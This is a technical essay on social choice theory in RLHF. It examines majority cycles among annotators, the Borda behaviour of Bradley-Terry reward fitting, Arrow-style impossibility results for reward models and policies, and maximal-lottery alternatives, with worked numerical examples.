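A majority cycle requires at least three responses and, if each annotator's own preferences are coherent, at least three annotators. Two annotators form a majority only when they agree, so a majority cycle would also be a cycle in each one's own preferences. The dataset of Nemotron responses has enough annotators but too few responses, while CoVal has enough of both. In Community Alignment, annotators choose the best of four responses but don't rank the other three, so the data don't directly show which response the majority prefers in every pair.

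Ranking many responses doesn't guarantee a conflict either. An InstructGPT annotator who ranked nine responses produced 36 comparisons. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this data could contain cycles, since they know of no requirement that annotators give a strict ranking. But the passage they quote describes annotators ranking the responses, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle. If only one annotator ranks the responses to a prompt, fitting rewards to that prompt alone copies her ranking. She is then a dictator in Arrow's sense, though only for that prompt. Her disagreements with other annotators affect the result only because the reward model learns from many prompts together.

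Some datasets avoid cycles because of how they are built. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), the 2,243 prompts have an average of 1.05 accepted and 2.32 rejected responses. An expert wrote the accepted response in 91% of the 5,386 preference pairs. Each pair ranks an accepted response above a rejected one, so a cycle can arise only if one person accepts a response that another rejects. The labels don't show which rejected responses are worse than others, but a reward model trained on them will still rank the rejected responses.

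Four responses may also contain fewer than four distinct answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models, using everyday prompts. On average, 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional rather than secular values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. OpenAI also varied the responses in the study behind CoVal, where three of the four responses to each prompt represented different realistic opinions about how to answer it. If a dataset contains only similar responses, its lack of cycles may be due to the responses the developer left out, not agreement among annotators.

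### The voting rule inside a Bradley-Terry fit

If every response must have a number, the fitting procedure has to resolve any cycles. Halpern and colleagues prove that the usual procedure ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. Their proof assumes that the developer knows what share of annotators prefers each response to every other, and that the reward model can give each response any reward.

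Fix a prompt, and let P(y over z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The developer draws pairs of responses at random from some pool. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y over z) when z comes from the pool, which is y's average win rate. (If the draw sets a response against itself, that counts as a tie.) Training chooses the rewards that minimise the average of

−P(y over z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

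Now raise the reward of one response y by a tiny amount. The loss changes in proportion to the average, over z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z). At the minimum, a tiny change in any reward makes no difference to first order, so this average must be zero. Therefore

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y over z) = Borda score of y

The left side is the average win rate that the rewards predict for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate. The fit matches every response's actual average, even if it gets individual comparisons wrong. The predicted average depends on y only through its reward and increases with it. So a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

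Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it before Bradley and Terry. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023.

Mishra's profile shows how the fit resolves a cycle:

| Response | Against Yes | Against balanced | Against No | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45% | – | 75% | 60% |
| No | 70% | 25% | – | 47.5% |
| Yes | – | 55% | 30% | 42.5% |

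If all three responses are equally common, the balanced response has the highest reward, about 0.34 above No and 0.47 above Yes. These rewards predict that 62% of annotators prefer the balanced response to Yes, but only 45% do. The balanced response ranks first because its large win over No outweighs its narrow loss to Yes. If the developer removes No and refits the rewards, Yes has the higher reward by 0.20.

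The fit also violates Arrow's independence condition, which removing an alternative doesn't test. Just as under ranked pairs, the result reverses when the 45% group moves No from second place to last. Yes then wins 75% of its comparisons with No, which raises its average to 65%. The balanced response stays at 60%, so Yes now gets the higher reward.

In this idealised setting, RLHF satisfies Arrow's other conditions. It produces a complete and transitive ranking for any profile, and the ranking doesn't depend on which annotator holds which view, so no annotator is a dictator. If everyone prefers one response to another, the first does at least as well as the second against every other response and beats it in their direct comparison, so it gets the higher reward.

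The fit also depends on how often each kind of response appears in the pool. It therefore violates independence of clones, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-duplicates of an answer can affect the rewards. Suppose annotators treat different wordings of the same answer alike. In Mishra's profile, the balanced response then ranks above Yes if versions of No make up more than a tenth of the pool, and below Yes if they make up less. A developer that sampled twenty responses and happened to get one version of No would train its model towards Yes. If it got three, it would train the model towards the balanced response, even if its annotators' opinions were the same.

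Borda scores can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 55% of annotators rank the responses Yes, balanced, No, and the other 45% rank them balanced, No, Yes. Yes beats each of the others by 55% to 45%. But 45% of annotators prefer the balanced response to Yes and everybody prefers it to No, so its average win rate is 72.5%, compared with 55% for Yes, and it gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable. Many people would see that as an advantage on a contested moral question, but critics complain that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones.

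Some researchers use the Borda count openly. To compare their scores with the crowd's opinion, Hitzig and colleagues averaged each response's position in participants' rankings, which gives the same order as adding up Borda points.

Real reward models have less data and less freedom than the proof assumes, because they are trained on only some comparisons and one set of parameters has to score every response. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if the reward is a linear function of its parameters, the fitted model can rank a response below one that everybody considers worse. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a method that prevents this whenever its constraints have a solution. The method also ranks a response first if it beats all the others, and follows every majority if there are no cycles. When there is a cycle, the condition about following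 majorities is automatically satisfied, so it doesn't determine how to resolve the conflict.

### Recording only the majority's choice

Developers can change the voting rule by changing the labels they train on. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner, treating the minority's labels as noise. A 55 to 45 split then produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Each response's win rate becomes the share of its rivals that it beats, so the fitted model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland rule.

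Xiao and colleagues recommend this method when several annotators label each comparison. They prove that it respects unanimous preferences and always puts a majority's favourite first. It also puts a response first if that response beats every other, and if the majorities form a complete ranking, it reproduces that ranking. In the example with 55% and 45%, Yes would come first. (When all the majorities fit one ranking, the training loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards grow, so a developer has to stop training at some point or penalise large rewards. The order of the responses is correct in any case.)

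The Copeland rule is less help with Mishra's profile. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three get the same reward. Training then keeps the relative probabilities that the reference model gave these responses, so the annotators have no influence on the choice between them. The rule also violates independence. If the 45% group moves No to last place, Yes beats both rivals and ranks above the balanced response, though the two were tied before.

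Xiao and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why ordinary RLHF works. They assume only one annotator labels each comparison, because a second label would double the cost. With a single label, each response either wins or loses outright, as it does after a majority vote. If the labels contain a complete ranking, or a response that beats all the others, fitting the reward model to them will recover it. They describe this success as a largely incidental result of saving money.

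However, a response can win according to the labels without being the one that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer the balanced response to Yes, 60% would prefer it to No, and 60% would prefer Yes to No. The majorities rank the balanced response first, Yes second and No third. If the developer asks one randomly chosen annotator about each pair, the balanced response wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, and the three labels form a cycle 24% of the time. Xiao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the rewards are faithful to the labels, but so few labels are weak evidence of what annotators as a whole prefer. A cycle in such data may also result from which annotator happened to judge which pair.

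### How often majorities form cycles

Liu and colleagues estimate that majority preferences among three responses form a cycle in about 6% of cases. The estimate comes from a simulation that divides a population at random among the six possible strict rankings and treats every division as equally likely. It doesn't measure how annotators' opinions actually divide.

Their main theorem about cycles is that, if at least three annotators each rank the responses in a completely random order, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. With three annotators and three responses, 12 of the 216 combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle, or 1 in 18 (5.6%). Three hundred responses can be divided into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of those groups forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. But on average only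 5.6% of all groups of three form a cycle, however many responses there are. A cycle somewhere among 300 responses may have little effect on which one comes first.

Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to a model in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1. They conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences accurately.

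That conclusion seems too strong for this model. The chance that an annotator prefers y to z is the weight of y divided by the combined weight of y and z. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the reward. A reward model could therefore fit every percentage perfectly for the whole population the annotators come from, and no cycle would exist. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel can differ from the population by chance. If the weights all differ and the set of responses stays fixed, adding annotators makes cycles disappear. The result supports asking more people about each comparison at least as strongly as it supports abandoning reward models.

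Evidence about real annotators is limited. In *TASTE* (2026), designers judged AI-generated graphics by nine criteria, such as typography and colour accuracy. Random rankings would produce cycles 21.1% of the time in this study. Cycles should be more common than that if the designers belonged to factions with opposing tastes, and rarer if they roughly shared one order of preference but applied it inconsistently. The rate was at or below 21.1% for all nine criteria, and significantly below it for four. The researchers concluded that the designers had a weak shared order of preference. But the results for the other five criteria don't rule out random rankings, and factions seem more likely to form over the ethics of eating meat than over typography.

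The frequency of cycles also depends on which responses a reward model represents differently. A reward model typically converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the reward from that list (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*). Two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward.

In their example, annotators' preferences among three responses form Condorcet's cycle, with a two-thirds majority for each response over the next. Two features, each either 0 or 1, describe the responses as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. It therefore has only two alternatives to compare, and it wrongly predicts that annotators split evenly between the first response and the third. A model that uses both features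 can distinguish all three responses, but it can't match the percentages, because each response's reward would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or about 0.69, all the way round the cycle. So the number of alternatives that matters for Arrow's theorem depends partly on the reward model.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into one part caused by merging responses that annotators distinguish and another caused by inconsistencies that no reward can fit. They tested this on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. With more detailed embeddings, the error from merging fell and the error from inconsistency rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

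They take this to mean that more detailed embeddings can make a reward model worse. But a model with a more detailed embedding can always ignore the extra detail and give the same rewards as before, so the lowest possible total error can't increase. Any increase presumably comes from how they restricted or fitted the rewards. Their experiments also measure error, not the percentage of prompts with a majority cycle. (In describing Liu and colleagues' theorem, they write that cycles become certain as the number of annotators grows, when the theorem concerns the number of responses.)

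CoVal could provide a direct count of cycles for text, because about 17 people ranked the same four responses to each of nearly 1,000 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues' report focuses instead on the criteria that participants wrote and rated. Even a high count would need careful interpretation, because a cycle among responses that most people find acceptable is much less serious than one where most people would object to any winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, three annotators judged responses to 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts at least two of the three accepted more than one response.

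## Whether one deployed model is a single shared outcome

A critic of Mishra can argue that training has no single outcome for annotators to vote on, because a language model answers each prompt separately. One reply is that a developer deploys one model, and the same trained weights produce all its answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* takes this second view and describes training as collapsing many people's conflicting input into a single policy.

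Both descriptions are accurate, but Arrow's theorem has different consequences depending on whether annotators rank responses to one prompt, prompt-response pairs or whole policies.

### What the annotators are ranking

Suppose first that the alternatives are the responses to one prompt. For the question about eating meat, annotators rank the Yes, balanced and No responses, and the rule combines their rankings into one. All of Arrow's conditions make sense here, so a rule that meets the four other than non-dictatorship has a dictator, but only for that prompt. A question about debt has its own responses and its own set of annotators' rankings, so its dictator can be someone else. With a thousand prompts and a thousand annotators, each annotator could dictate one ranking. That may be a strange way to train a model, but it gives every annotator equal power, which is far from the tyranny that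 the word "dictator" suggests.

Dai and Fleisig prefer to treat each prompt-response pair as an alternative, because a reward model has to score any response to any prompt. They add that social choice theorists evaluate a rule by the axioms it satisfies, or by how much utility its voters lose under it, whereas developers evaluate a reward model by how well it does on prompts and responses outside the training data.

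Arrow's conditions can be stated for pairs of prompts and responses if an annotator can rank a balanced answer about meat against a cautious answer about debt. Dai and Fleisig assume that such comparisons are meaningful, but the labels don't record them and the trained policy doesn't depend on them. If a developer added 10 to the reward of every response about meat, the reward model would predict the same preferences between those responses. The best policy would also stay the same, because every policy's average reward would rise by the same amount. No user who asks about meat has to choose between an answer about meat and one about debt, so violating Arrow's conditions across prompts would harm nobody.

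The size of the reward gaps matters across prompts. If a model can't give the better response to both questions, training will favour the question with the larger gap, other things being equal. Arrow's rankings can't represent the size of these gaps, but Dai and Fleisig's conditions take it into account. They adapt the requirement that a majority's preferred alternative should win, averaging the strength of people's preferences instead of counting votes. If 60% of people prefer the Yes response by 1 unit and 40% prefer the balanced one by 3 units, the average favours the balanced response by 0.6. Their condition can therefore require the reward model to favour a response that the majority doesn't prefer.

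The remaining possibility is that people are choosing a whole policy. Conitzer and colleagues set aside one version, ranking all possible settings of a network's parameters, as "conceptually intractable". Nobody can tell which of two networks is better by inspecting their weights. But people can have views about how a model behaves, and a policy can be written as a list of answers, one for each prompt, if we ignore the possibility of answering the same prompt differently at different times. Two prompts with yes-or-no answers allow four policies, and twenty allow over a million.

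Policies fit Arrow's framework best, because the developer selects one for everybody. They are also the furthest from the data, since annotators never rank policies. Arrow's theorem requires at least three alternatives, so a single prompt with only two possible responses raises no difficulty. But two such prompts together give four possible policies, so the theorem can apply.

### Voting on each prompt separately

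Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain looks too strong for policies. Someone who prefers the Yes response about meat presumably prefers it whatever response the model gives about debt. Economists call such preferences separable.

Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, studied choices with several components when everyone's preferences are strict and separable. (This is Arunava Sen, not Amartya Sen.) A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. They showed that if the range of possible preferences is rich enough, every strategyproof rule is decomposable, meaning that it settles each component separately, using only preferences about that component. A developer that wanted a strategyproof way to choose a policy would then have to hold a separate vote on each prompt. If people might rank the responses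 to a prompt in any order, and at least three responses can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any strategyproof rule for that prompt has a dictator. With two responses, majority voting is strategyproof.

This result is about misreporting, and separable preferences don't make Arrow's conditions easier to satisfy. Suppose there are two prompts with yes-or-no answers, and write YN for the policy that answers Yes to the first and No to the second. Preferences are separable when an annotator's view about one prompt never depends on the answer to the other. An annotator with separable preferences whose favourite is YN must put NY last, but can rank YY and NN either way. Each of the four possible favourites allows two rankings in this way, which leaves 8 of the 24 possible strict rankings. Those 8 still include all six orders of any three policies. That is enough for Arrow's proof,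 because each step compares only three alternatives. So a rule that ranks policies and meets his other conditions still has a dictator.

To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to insist that developers don't need a collective ranking of policies, and there is a good case for that. Someone who asks about meat gets one answer and may never ask about debt, so hardly anybody encounters a whole policy the way citizens live under a government. Voting on each prompt also requires only information annotators can give. With two responses per prompt, May's theorem supports majority rule, and an annotator who is outvoted on one prompt can win on another.

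The trouble is that the same people can keep losing. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that most voters can be in the minority on most issues, even if a majority decides every issue. Suppose five annotators vote on three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | No | Yes |
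| Annotator 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Annotators 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two prompts out of three. If they care about all the prompts equally, they would rather have No to everything (NNN) than Yes to everything (YYY), and they are a majority. But majorities of 3 to 2 also favour changing each answer to Yes in turn, so they prefer YNN to NNN, YYN to YNN, and YYY to YYN. Together these preferences form a majority cycle among policies, although no single prompt has enough responses for one.

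Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the winning answers have at least 75% support on average. The paradox requires more than half of the annotators to each lose on more than half of the prompts, so over a quarter of all the votes must be for losing answers. In the table, the winning answers have 60% support on average.

Voting on each prompt separately can even produce a policy that every annotator likes less than another policy. Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 are the only ones, so the majority answer is No on every prompt. Suppose also that each of them cares more about the prompt on which she voted Yes than about the other two together. All three then prefer YYY to NNN, so prompt-by-prompt majority voting violates weak Pareto as a rule for choosing policies. Giving each prompt its own dictator can also violate weak Pareto. If annotator 2 decides the first prompt, annotator 3 the second and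 annotator 1 the third, the result is again NNN.

How much this matters depends on why the developer consults annotators. If annotators represent the public and have some authority over how the model behaves, a policy that all of them reject is hard to defend. If they only apply the developer's standard, an annotator who is outvoted on two prompts hasn't lost anything, so there is no reason to add up her wins and losses.

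Some preferences also aren't separable. An annotator might not mind whether a model writes jokes about politicians, so long as it treats both parties alike. She would accept a joke about one party if the model also jokes about the other, and otherwise want it to refuse. If the developer shows her only one of the two prompts, she can't express this preference in her label. Le Breton and Sen also consider people whose preferences are separable only between groups of components, and these groups may differ from person to person. A developer could put both jokes in one group and have annotators vote on them together, but it would first have to find out which prompts people connect.

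### One reward model for every prompt

Another problem with separate votes is that a developer usually can't carry out the result of one without affecting the others. If annotators prefer warmer answers to medical questions, training on their labels may also make the model's tax advice warmer.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied this in a simple setting. They describe each prompt-response pair by a list of numbers, its features, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every pair. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. Such a reward model can't produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three responses whose only feature is 0 for the first, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. A positive weight ranks them in one order and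 a negative weight in the reverse order, so the other four strict rankings are impossible.

Ge and colleagues make the problem easier by assuming that every annotator's own ranking also comes from a weighted sum of these features. They then ask for two things. One is weak Pareto, applied to rewards. The other, pairwise majority consistency, requires that, if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some set of weights can produce it, the fitted weights do produce it. They prove that standard fitting can violate both. The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. (*Axiom Satisfiability* reports that the proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but that correcting it saves the theorem.)

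The Pareto violation is surprising because Bradley-Terry fitting always respects unanimous preferences if each response can have any reward. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the violation using an example with only one annotator. In a numerical version of that example, the two features could be detail and warmth, and the annotator values a unit of detail at 0.5 and a unit of warmth at 1.

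| Response | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers a to c and c to b. Suppose the developer limits the weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1. The best fit puts a weight of almost 1 on detail and about 0.06 on warmth, because detail accounts for a's large lead over b and c. Since b and c differ so little, getting their order wrong barely increases the loss. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above c, even though the only annotator prefers c to b.

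When there are several annotators, their disagreement limits the size of the weights even if the developer doesn't. If some annotators prefer one response and others prefer its rival, a large reward gap in favor of the first response fits the second group's labels badly. Training therefore keeps the weights small, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences have the most influence on their values.

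Ge and colleagues replaced individual votes in the loss with the majority's verdict on each pair. This satisfies the majority condition, but they prove that any linear rule that considers only majority verdicts must sometimes violate Pareto. The restriction to weighted sums causes this, because Xiao and colleagues' similar method satisfies both conditions when rewards are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues then designed a linear rule that meets both. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the remaining response that wins the most majority contests, among those that some set of weights could place there while respecting every unanimous preference.

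A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. In their construction, two thirds of the voters care only about one feature and the other third only about another. The two groups agree about just one pair of responses, which are nearly identical. The disputed comparisons determine how the fitted reward slopes, and it slopes the wrong way near the pair they agree on. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that Pareto can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer.

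For these results, the reward model is chosen first, and the data are then constructed so that it fails. The polynomial construction needs 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 112 for degree 10. But a sufficiently flexible model could assign any required rewards to a fixed set of responses. Real reward models are very flexible, but they have to score far more responses than annotators have compared, so it is hard to tell from the theorems how often such failures occur in practice.

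Developers can also change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto if the feature differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. With the Bradley-Terry loss, this symmetry makes the fitted weights point in the same direction as the average of the annotators' weights, after rescaling each annotator's weights to the same length. If every annotator prefers one response to another, that response therefore gets the higher reward.

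An average can still overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of annotators care only about detail and 40% care only about warmth, so the fitted weights are in the ratio 6 to 4. If one response has one more unit of detail than its rival but two fewer units of warmth, 60% of annotators prefer it. It still gets the lower reward, because (6 × 1) − (4 × 2) is negative. Hollender and Kraiczy confirm that the majority condition can fail even with evenly spread data.

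For a developer with many annotators, the majority failures probably matter more than the Pareto ones. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that raters are less likely to all agree on a comparison as their number grows. They think Pareto is more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward model would be hard to justify if it preferred a response that was worse by all three principles.

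The method in *Axiom Satisfiability* meets both conditions by adding a separate correction to each response's linear reward, but these corrections don't exist for new responses. The researchers therefore also tried choosing weights that need few corrections. On a dataset of real annotators' labels, these weights violated the two conditions about 16% less often than ordinary Bradley-Terry weights.

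These failures occur because one set of weights has to score everything. They do not follow from Arrow's theorem. In the example with 60% and 40%, majorities form no cycle, and the larger group's ranking agrees with every majority.

### When the available models limit the votes

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) describes the connection between prompts more generally. It considers a population and a large set of issues, which for a language model could be prompts, each with the same number of possible outcomes. The developer can't ask everyone about every issue, so it draws random pairs of a person and an issue and learns how that person ranks the issue's outcomes. It must then choose a collective ranking for every issue, including those it never asked about. It can choose only from a limited set of combinations of rankings, one ranking per issue, which represents the policies a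 model can learn.

A small example shows what this restriction does. Suppose that a model gives each answer by weighing detail and warmth, and that three prompts each offer a choice between Yes and No:

- On prompt 1, the Yes response has one more unit of detail.
- On prompt 2, the Yes response has one more unit of warmth.
- On prompt 3, the Yes response has one unit less of each.

Annotator A values both features at 1, so she votes Yes, Yes, No. Annotator B values detail at 1 and warmth at −2, and votes Yes, No, Yes. Annotator C values detail at −2 and warmth at 1, and votes No, Yes, Yes. The majority answer is Yes on every prompt. But a model that answers Yes to the first two prompts must put positive weights on both features, which makes it answer No to the third, so no single set of weights can match the majority on all three.

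For issues with two outcomes, Qiu considers the rule that picks the available combination that agrees with the most sampled votes. In this example, YYY would agree with six of the nine votes, but no available model agrees with more than five. Three models agree with five, and each is one annotator's favourite. Whichever of these the developer picks, its answer to one prompt will match one annotator's vote and go against the other two.

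Qiu proves that with enough sampled votes, this rule gets close to the best result that any available combination could achieve for the whole population. The number of votes needed grows with the complexity of the set of combinations, which he measures by the largest number of issues on which every pattern of Yes and No is available. In the example, that number is two. A more flexible model can respect more of the majority's decisions, but the developer needs more votes to learn what those decisions are.

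Restricting the combinations also changes what a developer can reasonably require of a rule. If everyone wants Yes on one prompt and No on another, but every available model answers both prompts the same way, no rule can satisfy both preferences. Qiu therefore applies his Pareto condition only to pairs of available combinations that differ on a single point. If everyone agrees on that point, the rule should almost certainly not select the combination that goes against their shared preference.

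He then proves two theorems like Arrow's, but their conditions need to hold only with high probability because the votes are a random sample. His framework treats people as interchangeable, which already rules out dictators. The first theorem assumes that every combination is available. With three or more outcomes per issue, no rule can satisfy his versions of Pareto and independence and also reliably settle on an order for every two outcomes on which the population isn't evenly split.

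The second theorem allows the set of available combinations to be restricted. It requires only one issue with three outcomes that the developer can reorder freely while staying within that set. For example, the conditions conflict again if a developer can put the Yes, balanced and No responses about meat in any order without changing its other answers. Qiu's condition for this conflict is that the permitted changes form a cycle. Without such a cycle, a suitable rule exists for at least some restricted sets of combinations, but he leaves open whether one exists for all of them.

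This complicates the argument that a model escapes Arrow's theorem because it gives many answers. As a developer becomes able to set each answer more independently, the case for treating prompts separately gets stronger, but each prompt with three or more responses also becomes more like Arrow's original problem. Connections between prompts can remove that conflict, but they do so by making some majority or even unanimous decisions impossible to carry out.

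### Summarising a model by one vector

The most literal account of a deployed model as one shared outcome is in Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They treat each request to the deployed model, which they call a query, as a choice between two responses. Let α be the list of differences in features between the first response and the second, and let P be the probability that the model gives the first. They define the model's impact as

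impact = average over queries of α × (P − ½)

The average reflects how often each query occurs. If annotator n values the features by weights θₙ, her welfare is

welfare of n = θₙ · impact

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A welfare of zero is what she would get from a model that tossed a coin on every query.

If prompts 1 and 2 from the last example are equally common, a model that always answers Yes has an impact of ½ × ½ = 0.25 on each feature. Annotator A, who values both features at 1, gets a welfare of 0.5. Annotator B, who values warmth at −2 and the other feature at 1, gets 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so she would be better off with a model that answers by coin toss.

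Every annotator evaluates the same vector of impacts, just as every citizen evaluates the same government, even though each annotator might care about different queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides. Total welfare is highest at the point in this set that is farthest in the direction of the annotators' average weights. Choosing that point avoids Arrow's theorem because it adds up how strongly different people feel, rather than using only their rankings.

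However, their measure of strength is open to question. They estimate each person's weights by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to that person's choices. Under that model, people with larger weights choose more predictably. A careful annotator could therefore count as caring more than a careless one with equally strong feelings.

For developers worried about misreporting, Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider rules that ignore strength of preference and have annotators vote on each query separately. Any such rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to give it. This is because an annotator's welfare is a sum over queries, and her vote on each query affects only that query's term, for which voting honestly is best. Majority voting and following a randomly chosen annotator both meet the condition.

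They prove that these rules are also "unanimous", but only in the sense that when all annotators have identical preferences, they get the result they like best. This is much weaker than the Pareto condition. Take the earlier example, where majority voting gave NNN although everyone preferred YYY, and suppose that the three prompts concern unrelated features and each annotator values her favourite at 3 and the others at −1. Each annotator then gets a welfare of −1/6 from NNN and 1/6 from YYY, so majority voting leaves everyone worse off than coin tosses would, even though it is strategyproof and "unanimous".

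The results of separate votes must still fit into one model. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single setting of the parameters can reproduce the impact of following a random annotator, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. Their description of the possible impacts implies the same for every query-by-query rule they consider, including majority voting. However, a model that reproduces a rule's impact may not give the same answers as the rule.

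In the three-prompt example, the majority wants Yes on every prompt, which no set of weights can deliver. If the prompts are equally common, answering Yes to all three has zero impact, because the lower detail and warmth on prompt 3 cancel out the gains on the first two. Setting both weights to zero also has zero impact, but the model then answers every prompt at random. Each annotator's total welfare is the same either way, but someone who asks only the first question gets a random answer instead of the one that two thirds of annotators preferred. Matching the impact is therefore enough only if gains on one prompt can make up for losses on another, and anyone who thinks prompts should be treated separately would deny that.

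Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same idea to describe ordinary RLHF. If training and deployment involve the same mix of queries, the fitted model has the same impact as picking a random annotator for each query and following her choice. When annotators choose without noise, this procedure is one of the paper's strategyproof voting rules. The result assumes that the deployed model gives each response as often as the reward model predicts annotators would choose it. A developer who trains the policy to favour high-reward responses more sharply will get a different impact.

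They tested several rules on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. The responses came from the Community Alignment dataset. They reduced each response to 15 features and estimated feature weights for each of 2,387 annotators. They compared maximising total welfare, ordinary RLHF and following a random annotator. Under all three, annotators' welfare varied widely, and some annotators did worse than they would have with coin tosses.

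A fourth rule maximised total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. It eliminated the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of annotators. Following a random annotator can in theory lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, but it lost only a limited share in these four datasets.

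These findings give some support to treating a deployed model as a shared outcome, since one model left annotators with very different levels of welfare. But Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated that welfare from estimated preferences. They acknowledge that their results are only approximate if the features omit something people care about or if training changes the features. Their measure also counts how much annotators like answers that mostly go to other people.

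## Answering the same prompt many times: lotteries over responses

An election happens once and has to produce a winner, but a language model can answer the same prompt many times. When many people ask whether it is wrong to eat meat, the model can give some of them the Yes response and others the balanced one. The developer's policy can therefore assign each prompt a probability distribution over responses instead of a single response. Social choice theorists call such a distribution a lottery.

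Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) observe in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a language model already gives every possible response some probability. Training it on people's preferences therefore amounts to choosing a rule that turns rankings into lotteries. They recommend maximal lotteries, a rule Kreweras proposed in 1965, and argue that it avoids Arrow's impossibility result.

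### The lottery that no rival beats

Imagine two developers who each choose a lottery, p and q, over the same responses. Someone draws one response from each lottery and asks a random annotator which is better. Let M(y, z) be the percentage of annotators who prefer y to z minus the percentage who prefer z to y. The expected margin of p over q is

sum over all y and z of p(y) × q(z) × M(y, z)

A maximal lottery is a p for which this number is never negative, whatever q the rival chooses. In game theory, it is a mixed strategy (a way of choosing at random) that can't lose on average, like playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. If one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery selects that response every time.

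In Mishra's profile no response does that. Yes beats the balanced response by 10 points (55 to 45), the balanced response beats No by 50, and No beats Yes by 40. The maximal lottery gives Yes with probability 0.5, the balanced response with probability 0.4 and No with probability 0.1. It ties with each of the three responses:

- Against Yes, it gains 0.1 × 40 = 4 points from No and loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 from the balanced response.
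- Against the balanced response, it gains 0.5 × 10 = 5 from Yes and loses 0.1 × 50 = 5 from No.
- Against No, it gains 0.4 × 50 = 20 from the balanced response and loses 0.5 × 40 = 20 from Yes.

A rival that mixes the responses also ties, because its result is an average of these three.

Yes gets half the probability even though it has the lowest average win rate of the three. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so Yes has a large share because the margin between the balanced response and No is 50 points. These proportions are the only ones that give a rival no advantage, and they don't measure popularity.

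### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, had already proposed a way to train a model towards such lotteries. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the preference model doesn't have to give each response a single score, it can represent all three majorities in Mishra's cycle.

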